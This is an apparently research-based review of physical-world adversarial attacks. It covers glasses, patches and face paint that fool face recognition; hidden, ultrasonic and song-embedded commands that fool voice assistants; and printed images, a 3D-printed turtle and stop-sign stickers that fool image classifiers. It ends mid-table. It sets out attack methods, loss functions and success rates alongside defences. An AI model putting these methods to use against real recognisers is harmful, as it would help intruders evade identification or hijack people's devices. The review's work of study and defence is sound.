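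Before the main tests, the researchers pasted harmless generated glasses onto photographs and found that these alone made the ten-person network fail 7.81% of the time and the 143-person network 26.87% of the time. They then retrained the networks on faces with glasses, which cut both rates to 5% or less. In the dodging tests on the four retrained networks, the 2016 method still worked for Bauer and Bhagavatula in about 95% of video frames, so its success can't have been mainly due to the networks' unfamiliarity with glasses. Nearly all of its failures were with Sharif, for whom it worked in an average of 9% of frames. The new method raised his average to 95%.

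The new glasses also worked under different lighting. The researchers placed a lamp to one side and varied the light from the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. The researchers had measured how the glasses' colours changed with the light and built this into the training. Without that step, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. However, on the networks based on Parkhi's, turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success.

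Attackers also do not each need a personal pair of glasses. In digital tests, the researchers trained generators on 100 people and picked the ten most effective pairs. At least one of the ten worked for 92% of the people outside that group on one of the two 143-person networks and 94% on the other.

To test inconspicuousness, they showed 301 people online a mixture of real and adversarial patterns and asked which ones an algorithm had made. Participants judged 61% of the real patterns to be real, compared with 45% of the patterns used in physical attacks with the new method and 34% of those with the 2016 method. The participants saw flat pictures of frames, all of one shape, and were looking for fakes. The study didn't test whether a guard would notice the glasses on someone's face.

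### Do norms measure what people notice?

The glasses attack doesn't fit the norm limits that most image research uses, because it can change the pixels under the frames by any amount. In digital tests for the 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues tried limiting the change. With an L-infinity limit of 0.12, impersonation succeeded at most 13% of the time, compared with at least 88% for the generator. A looser limit of 0.47 restored most of the success, but participants judged only 30% of the resulting patterns to be real, about the same as the 31% for patterns with no limit.

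Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined whether a small norm is a good stand-in for "looks the same". That would require every similar-looking picture to have a small norm and every picture with a small norm to look similar. Earlier work had already shown that the first condition fails. Slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 photograph leaves it looking much the same to a person, but in two examples it changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, some of them by 0.87 or more.

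To test the second half, they recruited 399 people online and asked them to label pictures. One group saw ordinary pictures, another saw adversarial examples designed to fool only the network, and a third saw pictures designed to fool people as well. The changes made to the two altered sets had similar norms. To make the third group's pictures for L0, a team member edited digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. For the other two norms, the attack was designed to make the pictures score badly on a standard measure of visual similarity.

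| Norm and size | Pictures | Ordinary | Fooling the network | Fooling people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the shares of labels that people got right. The result is clearest for the digits, where changing fewer than one pixel in twenty made nearly everyone see a different digit. Designers who defend a network by training it to keep the original label for every picture within such a limit are therefore sometimes training it to disagree with people.

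The CIFAR-10 results need more caution because their limits are far looser than those usually used today. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 limit of 6 is 12 times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might not be fooled at smaller limits. They also point out that people can label a picture correctly and still notice a change, and they recommend that researchers test similarity on people as well as with formulas.

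### Worn attacks on current face recognition

Most recognisers now turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of choosing from a fixed set of people. They compare this embedding with that of a stored photograph and report a match if the cosine similarity between the two is above a threshold. An attacker who wants to dodge such a system has to push the similarity below that threshold.

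Researchers have since moved the perturbation from glasses to hats, stickers, makeup, fabric masks and projected light. *Face De-Identification*, a survey by Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), treats the 2016 glasses as the foundation of this work. It considers flat accessories limited because anti-spoofing checks can detect them and they work less well on commercial systems. It reports more success with 3D-printed pieces worn on the face, which got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access-control systems.

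Three recent tests show that an attack's success now depends heavily on the recogniser. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch that works for different wearers. They used about 10,000 similarity scores from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, and needed no gradients. Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, an older recogniser that the researchers had not queried when designing the patch, did so in 92 to 99%.

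The FaceNet figure is probably due in large part to weaknesses in FaceNet itself. In digital tests, pasting a piece of another person's forehead over the same area fooled FaceNet 68% of the time, but ArcFace only 6% of the time. The pattern's result against ArcFace is better evidence that the pattern itself works, although ArcFace was also the model used to design it.

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people and tested how accurately ten face recognisers could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Their best pattern cut average accuracy from 99.5% to 80.2%, while a random pattern cut it to 94.9%. The two versions of FaceNet fell to 55% and 49%, but the largest conventional network stayed at 95% and three transformer-based ones at 91 to 94%. Glasses had caused errors in the earlier experiments,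 but here the recognisers were on average about 1.9 percentage points more accurate for participants who wore their own, although FaceNet was not.

The same study shows that simulations can exaggerate how well an attack works. When the researchers used an image generator to add the best pattern to photographs, average accuracy fell to 26%, compared with 80% on real painted faces. Some participants reported that Face ID would no longer unlock their phones, and the researchers suggest that its threshold is stricter. They also expect such attacks to work better when a system searches a large database, because strangers' faces are then more likely to score above the right one. This may partly explain the forehead patch's success, since Kaznacheev and colleagues had ArcFace search a database of other people's faces.

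The best evidence for a commercial camera comes from *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026). Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths with an adversarial pattern on its screen. The researchers had designed the patterns using three public recognisers, without access to the camera's model. The camera failed to identify the volunteers in 56% of trials, compared with 24 to 28% for three earlier attacks shown on the same screen. A blank screen or a random pattern did not have this effect. Without the smoothness term from 2016, the attack succeeded in only 48% of trials, although the researchers had expected a phone screen to make the term unnecessary.

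In 2016, an attacker needed the network's weights to make glasses that worked on a real face, and these newer attacks don't require them. But none of the three tests tried impersonation, which an intruder would usually need. The attacks are also much more conspicuous than Sharif and colleagues wanted, since anyone can see a forehead patch, a painted face or a phone held over the mouth. According to Wei and colleagues, even researchers who try to make their attacks inconspicuous mostly argue that they are, without measuring it.

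## How were speech recognisers attacked?

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers attacked speech recognisers in two ways. Some made sounds that phones acted on as commands but that people heard as noise or could not hear at all. Others slightly altered an ordinary recording so that people still heard the original but the recogniser transcribed something else. The second method is more like the image attacks, and it proved much harder. Until January 2018, no published attack could make a recogniser transcribe an altered recording as whatever sentence the attacker chose.

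### From sound to text

A recogniser processes sound in stages, and different attacks exploit different stages. The figures below are for CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail.

1. **Recording.** The microphone turns sound into a voltage, a filter removes frequencies too high for people to hear, and a converter measures the voltage thousands of times per second. Ultrasonic attacks exploit the microphone.
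2. **Framing.** Software discards stretches that are too quiet to be speech and cuts the rest into overlapping frames. A Sphinx frame has 410 samples and lasts about 26 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds.
3. **Feature extraction.** The software measures the energy at each frequency, adds it up in 40 bands that roughly follow human hearing, takes logarithms, and compresses the result to 13 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The earliest hidden commands exploit this stage.
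4. **Acoustic model.** A statistical model or neural network gives the probability of each speech sound or letter in each frame. White-box attacks work backwards from these probabilities to the waveform.
5. **Decoding.** A search combines the probabilities into the most likely text.

The whole of feature extraction fits into one formula:

MFCC(x) = C · log(B · ‖Ax‖²)

Here x is a frame, the squaring and the logarithm apply to each number separately, and A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers. An attacker who knows these tables can compute gradients through this stage. Reducing a frame from 410 numbers to 13 also discards most of its information, so many sounds that are quite different to a listener have nearly the same features.

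### Sounds rebuilt from their features

People had noticed that Google Now, Google's voice assistant at the time, often mistook the spoken words "cocaine noodles" for its wake phrase, "OK Google". In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to cause such mistakes on purpose.

One attack program takes a spoken command, computes its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) and converts them back into sound. The MFCCs don't fully determine the sound, so the conversion adds noise. The attacker can make the result rougher by adjusting four settings: the length of each frame, the gap between frames, the number of frequency bands and the number of coefficients. The aim is to keep just enough information for the recogniser while removing as much as possible of what people listen for. This doesn't require knowing how the recogniser works, only that it probably uses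 features like MFCCs. The attacker keeps trying settings until the machine accepts the command and a person can't make it out.

Vaidya and colleagues tested five commands on a Samsung phone about 30 cm from a pair of speakers in a quiet room. Two of the researchers each listened to around 500 candidate sounds and picked 105 in total. They then narrowed these down using paid online listeners, favouring the sounds that people found hardest to understand. All the selected commands worked on the phone. More than 95% of listeners understood the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly, but their guesses at the mangled version included "cookie coo coo" and "I can't go back". Longer commands were easier to guess, and more people recognised "facebook.com" than the less famous "xkcd.com".

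### Hidden voice commands on real phones

In 2016 the same four researchers joined Carlini, David Wagner and others to repeat the black-box attack under harder conditions. They tested it on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's recogniser, in a conference room. The speakers playing the commands were about three metres from the phones, while ceiling speakers played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause as background noise.

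The table gives the share of trials in which the phones recognised each phrase and the share of transcriptions in which online workers understood it. Each phone figure comes from 40 trials, with the command 15 decibels louder than the background.

| Phrase | Phones, ordinary | Phones, obfuscated | People, ordinary | People, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
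| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked very well on "OK Google". People understood the obfuscated command only a quarter as often as the normal one, while phones recognised it at least as often. The attack failed on "call 911", which people understood more often when it was obfuscated. Carlini and colleagues had thought this version was unintelligible, but they already knew what it said, which made it hard for them to judge whether others would understand it. They suggest that an attacker should test several rounds of candidate commands on strangers.

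The workers could replay each sound and earned a bonus for a correct answer, so they had a better chance of understanding it than a phone's owner who hears it once. Four of the researchers judged whether each transcription had the right meaning, without knowing which version the worker had heard. The attack on "turn on airplane mode" looks less successful when the transcriptions are scored by speech sounds, because 47% of listeners got at least half of the obfuscated phrase right.

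Distance and noise limited the attack. The phones stopped recognising speech when the speakers were more than 3.5 metres away, or when the command was less than 5 decibels louder than the background. With little noise, the phones' success rate in transcribing the obfuscated commands was often 80% or higher.

### Building a command from the model's own parameters

For the white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues targeted Sphinx, whose code and parameters are public. They first used gradient descent to find sounds with the same MFCCs as a spoken command, but these sounds were no harder to understand than those from the black-box attack.

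Two changes improved the attack on the Sphinx speech recogniser. Sphinx divides each phoneme, a unit of speech sound, into a beginning, a middle and an end, and looks for these states in order. Instead of copying the features of a real recording, the new attack searched for any features that would produce the right sequence of states. It also made each phoneme as short as possible, aiming for four frames rather than the dozen or so in normal speech. Shortening the phonemes has little effect on Sphinx's model but makes the speech much harder for people to understand.

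The attack builds the sound one frame at a time. Each frame shares its first 250 samples with the previous one, which leaves 160 to choose. The program calculates which 13 features would score best for the next state, then uses gradient descent to find samples whose features come close to those.

Sphinx recognised these sounds when it received them as audio files but not when a loudspeaker played them, partly because they contained sudden spikes that no loudspeaker can reproduce. The researchers added a penalty for spikes, similar to the penalty for unprintable colours used to make the printed glasses that year. During the optimisation, they also played each candidate sound aloud, recorded it, and adjusted the target features by the difference between the features they wanted and those in the recording. One command, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours to make.

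Sphinx then recognised that command in 82 of 100 attempts, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room. People understood only 1 of 377 white-box commands, compared with 230 of 310 ordinary ones. In another test, the researchers placed an obfuscated phrase between two spoken ones, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

The evidence about people is much broader than the evidence about the speech recogniser, which comes from one phrase played through one speaker. Sphinx also used an older kind of acoustic model that neural networks were already replacing.

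Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, use adversarial speech as a case study of how researchers compare people with machines. They argue that people may perceive more than they can report, so such comparisons can underestimate how much human and machine perception overlap. The white-box results are slight evidence of this, since 10% of the transcriptions contained at least half of the right speech sounds, although only one had the right meaning.

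### Beeps, puzzles, filters and classifiers

Carlini and colleagues also examined several defences. The easiest to add is a beep, vibration or light whenever the device accepts a command. An attacker could hardly cancel out a beep, because they would have to match it exactly at both of the owner's ears and at the device's microphone. But people get used to alerts and ignore them.

A device could instead ask its owner to confirm a command by solving an audio CAPTCHA, a spoken puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines. The researchers fed Google's recogniser 50 puzzles from each of two services, and it solved more than half of one set and more than two-thirds of the other without errors. A device could also check that the voice is its owner's, but software can imitate voices, and owners may turn the check off if it sometimes rejects them.

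The other two defences process the sound itself. One is a filter that deletes random samples before recognition. An obfuscated command is already barely recognisable, so losing more of the sound should make it fail. Keeping 92% of the samples lowered the share of obfuscated sentences that Google transcribed correctly from 41.7% to 26.6%, and reduced accuracy on ordinary speech by about 1%. Keeping 80% lowered the share to 7.5%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary speech by about 14%.

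A simple classifier did better, detecting 99.8% of black-box commands while rejecting 0.2% of ordinary ones. When tested on 51 white-box commands, a type it had not been trained on, it caught 69%. The researchers did not try to design commands to get past the filter or the classifier, and they acknowledged that an attacker might succeed.

### Ultrasound and the microphone

Hidden commands are still audible. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) exploited the microphone instead of the recogniser to make commands that people can't hear.

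They transmit the command on an ultrasonic carrier wave, with a frequency f above 20 kHz. The strength of the wave rises and falls with the voice signal m(t), as in AM radio:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

If microphones were perfectly linear, the filter behind them would remove all of this. But a real microphone slightly distorts its input, and its output is roughly A·s + B·s², where A and B are constants. The squared term works out as:

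s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

The part with the cosine is still ultrasound, so the filter removes it. The other part expands to ½ + m + ½m², which contains the original voice signal m. The device records the command almost as if someone had spoken it. Every component of the transmitted sound has to be above 20 kHz to stay inaudible, so a voice signal that extends to 6 kHz needs a carrier above 26 kHz.

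The researchers tested 16 kinds of device and seven recognisers, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, and nearly all the attacks succeeded. Their range depended mostly on the device's hardware. It was 175 cm for an iPhone 4s and 165 cm for an Amazon Echo, but only 10 cm for an Audi car. Background noise also affected success. The command "turn on airplane mode" worked on an Apple Watch every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise.

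Siri is supposed to respond only to its owner's "Hey Siri". Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others also woke it. They also woke it with a phrase spliced together from recordings of the words "he", "cake", "city" and "carry". Most of the tests used laboratory equipment, but a smartphone with less than $3 of extra parts worked from up to 27 cm away.

In this attack the recogniser correctly transcribes the signal that the microphone delivers, so a better microphone would help but a more robust model would not. The iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the control commands, and the wake phrase worked on it only from 2 cm. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect the attack from traces that the distortion leaves in the recording. It was right on all 14 test samples, but that is too few to show much about its accuracy. According to the survey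 *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a 2021 method called EarArray detected such commands with 99% accuracy by using the fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound.

### Altering an existing recording

In *Houdini* (2017), Cisse, Adi and colleagues attacked a neural network that transcribes speech, starting from ordinary recordings. The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the length of the correct transcript. An attacker would like to raise this number directly, but counting errors gives no gradient. They therefore multiplied it by a smooth factor:

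loss = P[g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ] · errors(y, ŷ)

Here g is the network's score for a transcript, y is the correct transcript, ŷ is the transcript the network predicts, and γ is a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The probability P changes smoothly as the scores change, so the attack can use its gradient.

With the smallest perturbation tested, this attack caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as that of an attack using the network's ordinary training loss. Listeners asked to match a sound to the original or the altered version were right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cisse and colleagues also played some of the altered recordings to an Android phone, which used a Google recogniser whose internals they had no access to. It transcribed "her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted".

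Cisse and colleagues had much less success when they wanted a particular wrong transcript. If the target phrase sounded like the original, the network's output moved towards it. Otherwise, the network made mistakes, but not necessarily the intended ones. They concluded that targeted attacks were much more difficult for speech than for vision.

### Any sentence from any recording

Six months later, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that targeted attacks were possible after all. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open-source neural network. For each of the 50 frames in a second of audio, the network assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. The decoder turns a sequence of these symbols into text by merging repeated letters and then removing the blanks.

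Many sequences, called alignments, therefore produce the same text. In three frames, the word "no" has five alignments: nno, noo, no–, n–o and –no, where the dash is a blank. Suppose the network gives n a probability of 0.5, o 0.4 and the blank 0.1 in every frame. An alignment's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities, so the five alignments have probabilities of 0.10, 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The probability of "no" is their sum, 0.24. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that sum, about 1.43.

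This is called the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. Engineers use it for training because it doesn't require anyone to mark where each letter occurs in a recording. Carlini and Wagner used it to measure how far the network was from outputting their chosen phrase t. If x is the recording and δ the perturbation, the attack minimises:

‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

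Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit τ and tries again, until it can no longer find a solution. It computes the gradient back through the network and the feature extraction to the waveform, and it changes the whole recording at once, whereas the 2016 method worked frame by frame.

Carlini and Wagner measured loudness in decibels, comparing the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording:

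distortion = 20 · log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|)

The decibel measure is the perturbation's L-infinity norm relative to the recording's, on a logarithmic scale. At −20 decibels the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 it is a hundredth.

They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and tried to make the recogniser transcribe each one as ten different phrases. They counted an attempt as successful only if every character was right. Every attempt succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 decibels. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics processor, or a few minutes each when the attack made ten at once.

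The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation on symbols the network already gets right. If the target is "ABCD" and the network outputs "ABCX", the loss still rewards making the A more like an A. Carlini and Wagner had met a similar problem with images. Their improved attack keeps the alignment that the CTC attack found and penalises each frame only by how far another symbol's score exceeds the target symbol's, so the penalty is zero once the target symbol is ahead. They also gave each frame its own weight, because some letters are harder to produce than others. This lowered the distortion to −38 decibels, but the attack is guaranteed to work only with a simple decoder that picks the likeliest symbol in each frame. A decoder that compares many alignments often gives text close to the target but not identical.

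The table adds the results of some variations. The last column converts the decibels into the perturbation's peak as a share of the recording's.

| Task | Distortion | Relative peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to a chosen phrase, improved loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Text at 50 characters per second, the network's maximum | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
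| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Hiding speech from a recogniser took the least distortion. Carlini and Wagner think this is partly why long recordings were easier to alter than short ones, since an attack can hide the sounds it doesn't need and keep the rest.

They called the perturbations nearly inaudible but did not test this on listeners. A peak ratio is also a poor guide to what people notice, because a faint hiss is easier to hear in a pause than under a loud vowel. A year later, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) stated that people could easily identify the perturbations of existing targeted attacks. Its new attack used auditory masking, the tendency of one sound to hide another. The attack still made the recogniser output every full-sentence target, and a study with listeners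 found the changes effectively imperceptible.

A more serious limitation of the 2018 attack was that its examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Even faint random noise removed the false transcription. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived such noise by allowing about 10 decibels more distortion, and examples that survived MP3 compression by allowing about 15 decibels more, but they left playback through the air to later work.

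### A command inside a song

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked on that problem at about the same time in *CommanderSong*, using songs as the original recordings. People play music everywhere, and a song could reach many devices through a video or a radio broadcast.

One attack hides a spoken command in a song. It targets Kaldi, an open-source recogniser whose neural acoustic model identifies small sound states in each frame of audio. The attack runs the command through Kaldi and records the most likely state in every frame. It then uses gradient descent to alter the song until its most likely states match those of the command. For playback through the air, it adds random noise to the song during the optimisation so that the result doesn't depend on exact sample values.

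When Yuan and colleagues fed more than 200 altered songs directly to Kaldi, it recognised every command. The perturbations had about 1.4 to 4% of the song's power. (These figures come from average power, so they aren't comparable with Carlini and Wagner's peak ratios.)

To test the attack through the air, Yuan and colleagues played songs with two different commands through three speakers, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away, and sent the recordings to Kaldi. They reported success rates of 60 to 96%, depending on the speaker and the command. However, these rates measure the share of words recognised, not of complete commands, so a phone might have carried out fewer commands than they suggest.

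These songs also needed much larger changes than the versions made for direct input. By the paper's signal-to-noise figures, the perturbation had roughly 70% as much power as the song. None of the 204 people surveyed identified a word of any command, but on average 65% noticed something abnormal in these songs, and many blamed the speaker. For the direct-input versions, 15 to 28% noticed something abnormal.

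Yuan and colleagues proposed reducing the sampling rate as a defence. At 70% of the original rate, Kaldi still recognised 91% of ordinary commands but only 8% of the commands in the songs made for playback. As with the 2016 filter, they didn't test an attack that took the defence into account.

### Why was speech harder than images?

An attacker can make an image classifier output a particular label by raising that label's score. A speech recogniser gives probabilities for individual symbols but no score for a whole sentence, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. Much of the progress between *Houdini* and *Audio Adversarial Examples* therefore depended on the choice of loss function.

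Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe two other differences in *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech and speaker recognition. First, speech recognisers have a feature extraction stage, which most image classifiers lack. This stage complicates gradient attacks, but it also allows attacks that require little knowledge of the model, such as the rebuilt commands of 2015. Second, speech models carry information from one frame to the next, so a change at one moment affects later output, and the attacker has to optimise the changes to all frames together.

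Carlini and Wagner found that when they moved a recording in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, the CTC loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off long before the network output the target phrase. The method could still cause random errors, but its failure to produce chosen phrases suggests that the linear explanation of adversarial examples fits speech less well than images, at least over the distances a targeted attack has to cover.

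An attacker without access to the model faces a further obstacle. In their own experiments, Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-based examples almost never transferred from one speech recogniser to another. This was true even between two copies of a model trained separately with the same data, architecture, settings and random seeds.

Two of the earlier papers seem to contradict this, but their evidence is limited. Cisse and colleagues disrupted Google's transcriptions with recordings made for another network, but they did not choose what the wrong transcriptions would say. Yuan and colleagues found that some of their songs worked on iFLYTEK, a widely used Chinese recogniser, but they tested only three commands. Two of the commands worked on both of the company's products, while "airplane mode on" scored 66% on one and 0% on the other. None of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech.

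The image results were similar, since examples made for one ImageNet network often caused errors in others but seldom produced the chosen label. A chosen sentence is a far more specific target than one of 1,000 labels, so it is not surprising that attacks aimed at one transfer even less often. Black-box attacks that query the target directly do not need to transfer. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, reached an 87% success rate this way without knowing the model's design or parameters. However, their target was a speech classifier, so they had to change only a single label rather than a whole transcript.

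## Did the attacks work outside the laboratory?

By the end of 2017 researchers had fooled image recognisers with printed photographs, a plastic turtle, stickers on a road sign and a patch laid on a table. Nearly all of these tests used classifiers, which label a whole picture, but a self-driving car needs a detector, which first finds the sign in a street scene. Attacks using printed glasses and voice commands played through loudspeakers had also worked, but mostly indoors and within a few metres. Critics at first doubted that such attacks would work with a moving camera, and later doubted that a real attacker would have any use for them.

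### Photographs of printed pictures

In July 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary ImageNet photographs and adversarial versions of them on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone. They worked in normal indoor light, pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and did not adapt the perturbations for printing. A program used codes in the corners of each page to find every picture, straighten it and crop it to its original square. The researchers then gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3, the network they had attacked.

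They calculated a destruction rate, using only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The rate is the share of those pictures that the network labels correctly again from a photograph. If 60 pictures qualify and the network labels 15 of them correctly from the photographs, the destruction rate is 25%, and 75% of the perturbations have survived. The table gives the surviving share, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale. Each figure comes from a random sample of 102 pictures.

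| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 39% | 53% | 67% | 88% |
| Basic iterative method | 28% | 48% | 48% | 60% |
| Least-likely-class method | 18% | 10% | 14% | 28% |

FGSM, the simplest attack, was the most likely to still work after its images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods depend on finer patterns, which printing and photography easily destroy. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of those made with iterative methods.

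"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also reports results for pictures that the network misread with at least 80% confidence before printing. With this selection, the share still misread after being printed and photographed rose to 95% for FGSM at ε = 16, but fell from 28% to 12.5% for the least-likely-class method. So although high-confidence examples tend to transfer better between models, a confident error on the original file does not guarantee that the error will survive printing.

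Photographing a picture causes some errors even without an attack. At ε = 16, the network correctly labelled 80% of the photographed ordinary pictures but only 36% of the photographed FGSM ones. Some printed examples also fooled a phone app that ran a different network, though Kurakin and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

Later attacks did much better on the same test. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated it with attacks that calculated their loss from the network's predictions on the photographed prints. Perturbations of 2 to 16 levels reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, although the test used only six pictures.

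### A car approaching a stop sign

The straightening and cropping had removed most of the effect of angle and distance, which change constantly for a camera on a car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that these changes would protect self-driving cars. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures to fool YOLO, a widely used detector. They allowed large perturbations, with an FGSM ε of 51 out of 255. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO found the printed sign.

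| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at half a metre but made almost no difference at a metre and a half. The researchers also attached larger prints, one at a time, to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames per second. These prints were smaller and blurrier than a real sign, and the detector had to be closer to find them, whether or not they had been altered. It rarely misread the altered signs, and the clearest failure was one it took for a sports ball in two frames. The researchers argued that a car could therefore take a majority vote over recent frames, so a few errors at one distance would not matter.

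The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had little room to reduce detection further. The paper also reports evidence against its title. When Lu and colleagues computed FGSM patterns on a separate sign classifier, YOLO found 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, where it found 30% of the unaltered ones. They thought this was because these patterns were coarser and so remained visible from further away. They concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance, which may be long.

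More importantly, none of the attacks had been designed to work as the view changed. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

### Optimising over viewpoints

An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the changing view in the attack itself. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an altered image x′ that maximises:

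E[log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or added noise, and E is the average over many of them. LAB encodes colours so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The second term therefore keeps the altered image looking similar to the original x, and λ sets the weight of this term. At each step the attack draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and adjusts the image along the average gradient.

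Using the logarithm rewards patterns that work consistently across views. Suppose one pattern gives the target a probability of 0.9 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.5 from both. The average logarithms are −2.36 and −0.69, so the second pattern scores higher. Sharif and colleagues had used a simpler form of this idea when they optimised their glasses over about 30 photographs, but all of those showed the wearer from the front.

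For a solid object, the attacker controls the colours on its surface, and the transformation is the process of rendering the object in some pose. For any one pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues first tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. Under random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes of scale, shifts and noise, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time. In simulations of ten solid objects with 20 targets each, it did so 83.4% of the time on average. They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour, a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it.

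| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered 3D prints of the turtle and baseball correctly every time. When it gave the altered prints a wrong label other than the target, many of those labels were close to it, such as "revolver" instead of "rifle" for the turtle and "coffee" instead of "espresso" for the baseball.

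This settled the question of angle for a classifier but showed less about distance. The turtle's pattern was optimised for every rotation, but only for camera distances from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues had varied the distance by a factor of three. EOT gives no guarantee outside the range the attacker chooses, and a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation.

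### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took on the road sign directly. They wanted changes that people would see but ignore, so they confined the perturbation to patches that resembled graffiti. Their attack minimises:

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target)]

M is a mask, equal to 1 where a sticker will go and 0 elsewhere. NPS is the penalty for unprintable colours from Sharif and colleagues' work on the glasses. The average runs over pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in each one. Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because the researchers suspected that synthetic transformations alone would miss some physical effects. To decide where to put the stickers, they first let the attack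 change any part of the sign while favouring changes to few pixels, then placed the mask where the changes were concentrated.

The researchers trained two sign classifiers, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs with American stop signs added. In the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the driving tests, they filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier read the stop sign as the speed limit they had chosen.

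| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
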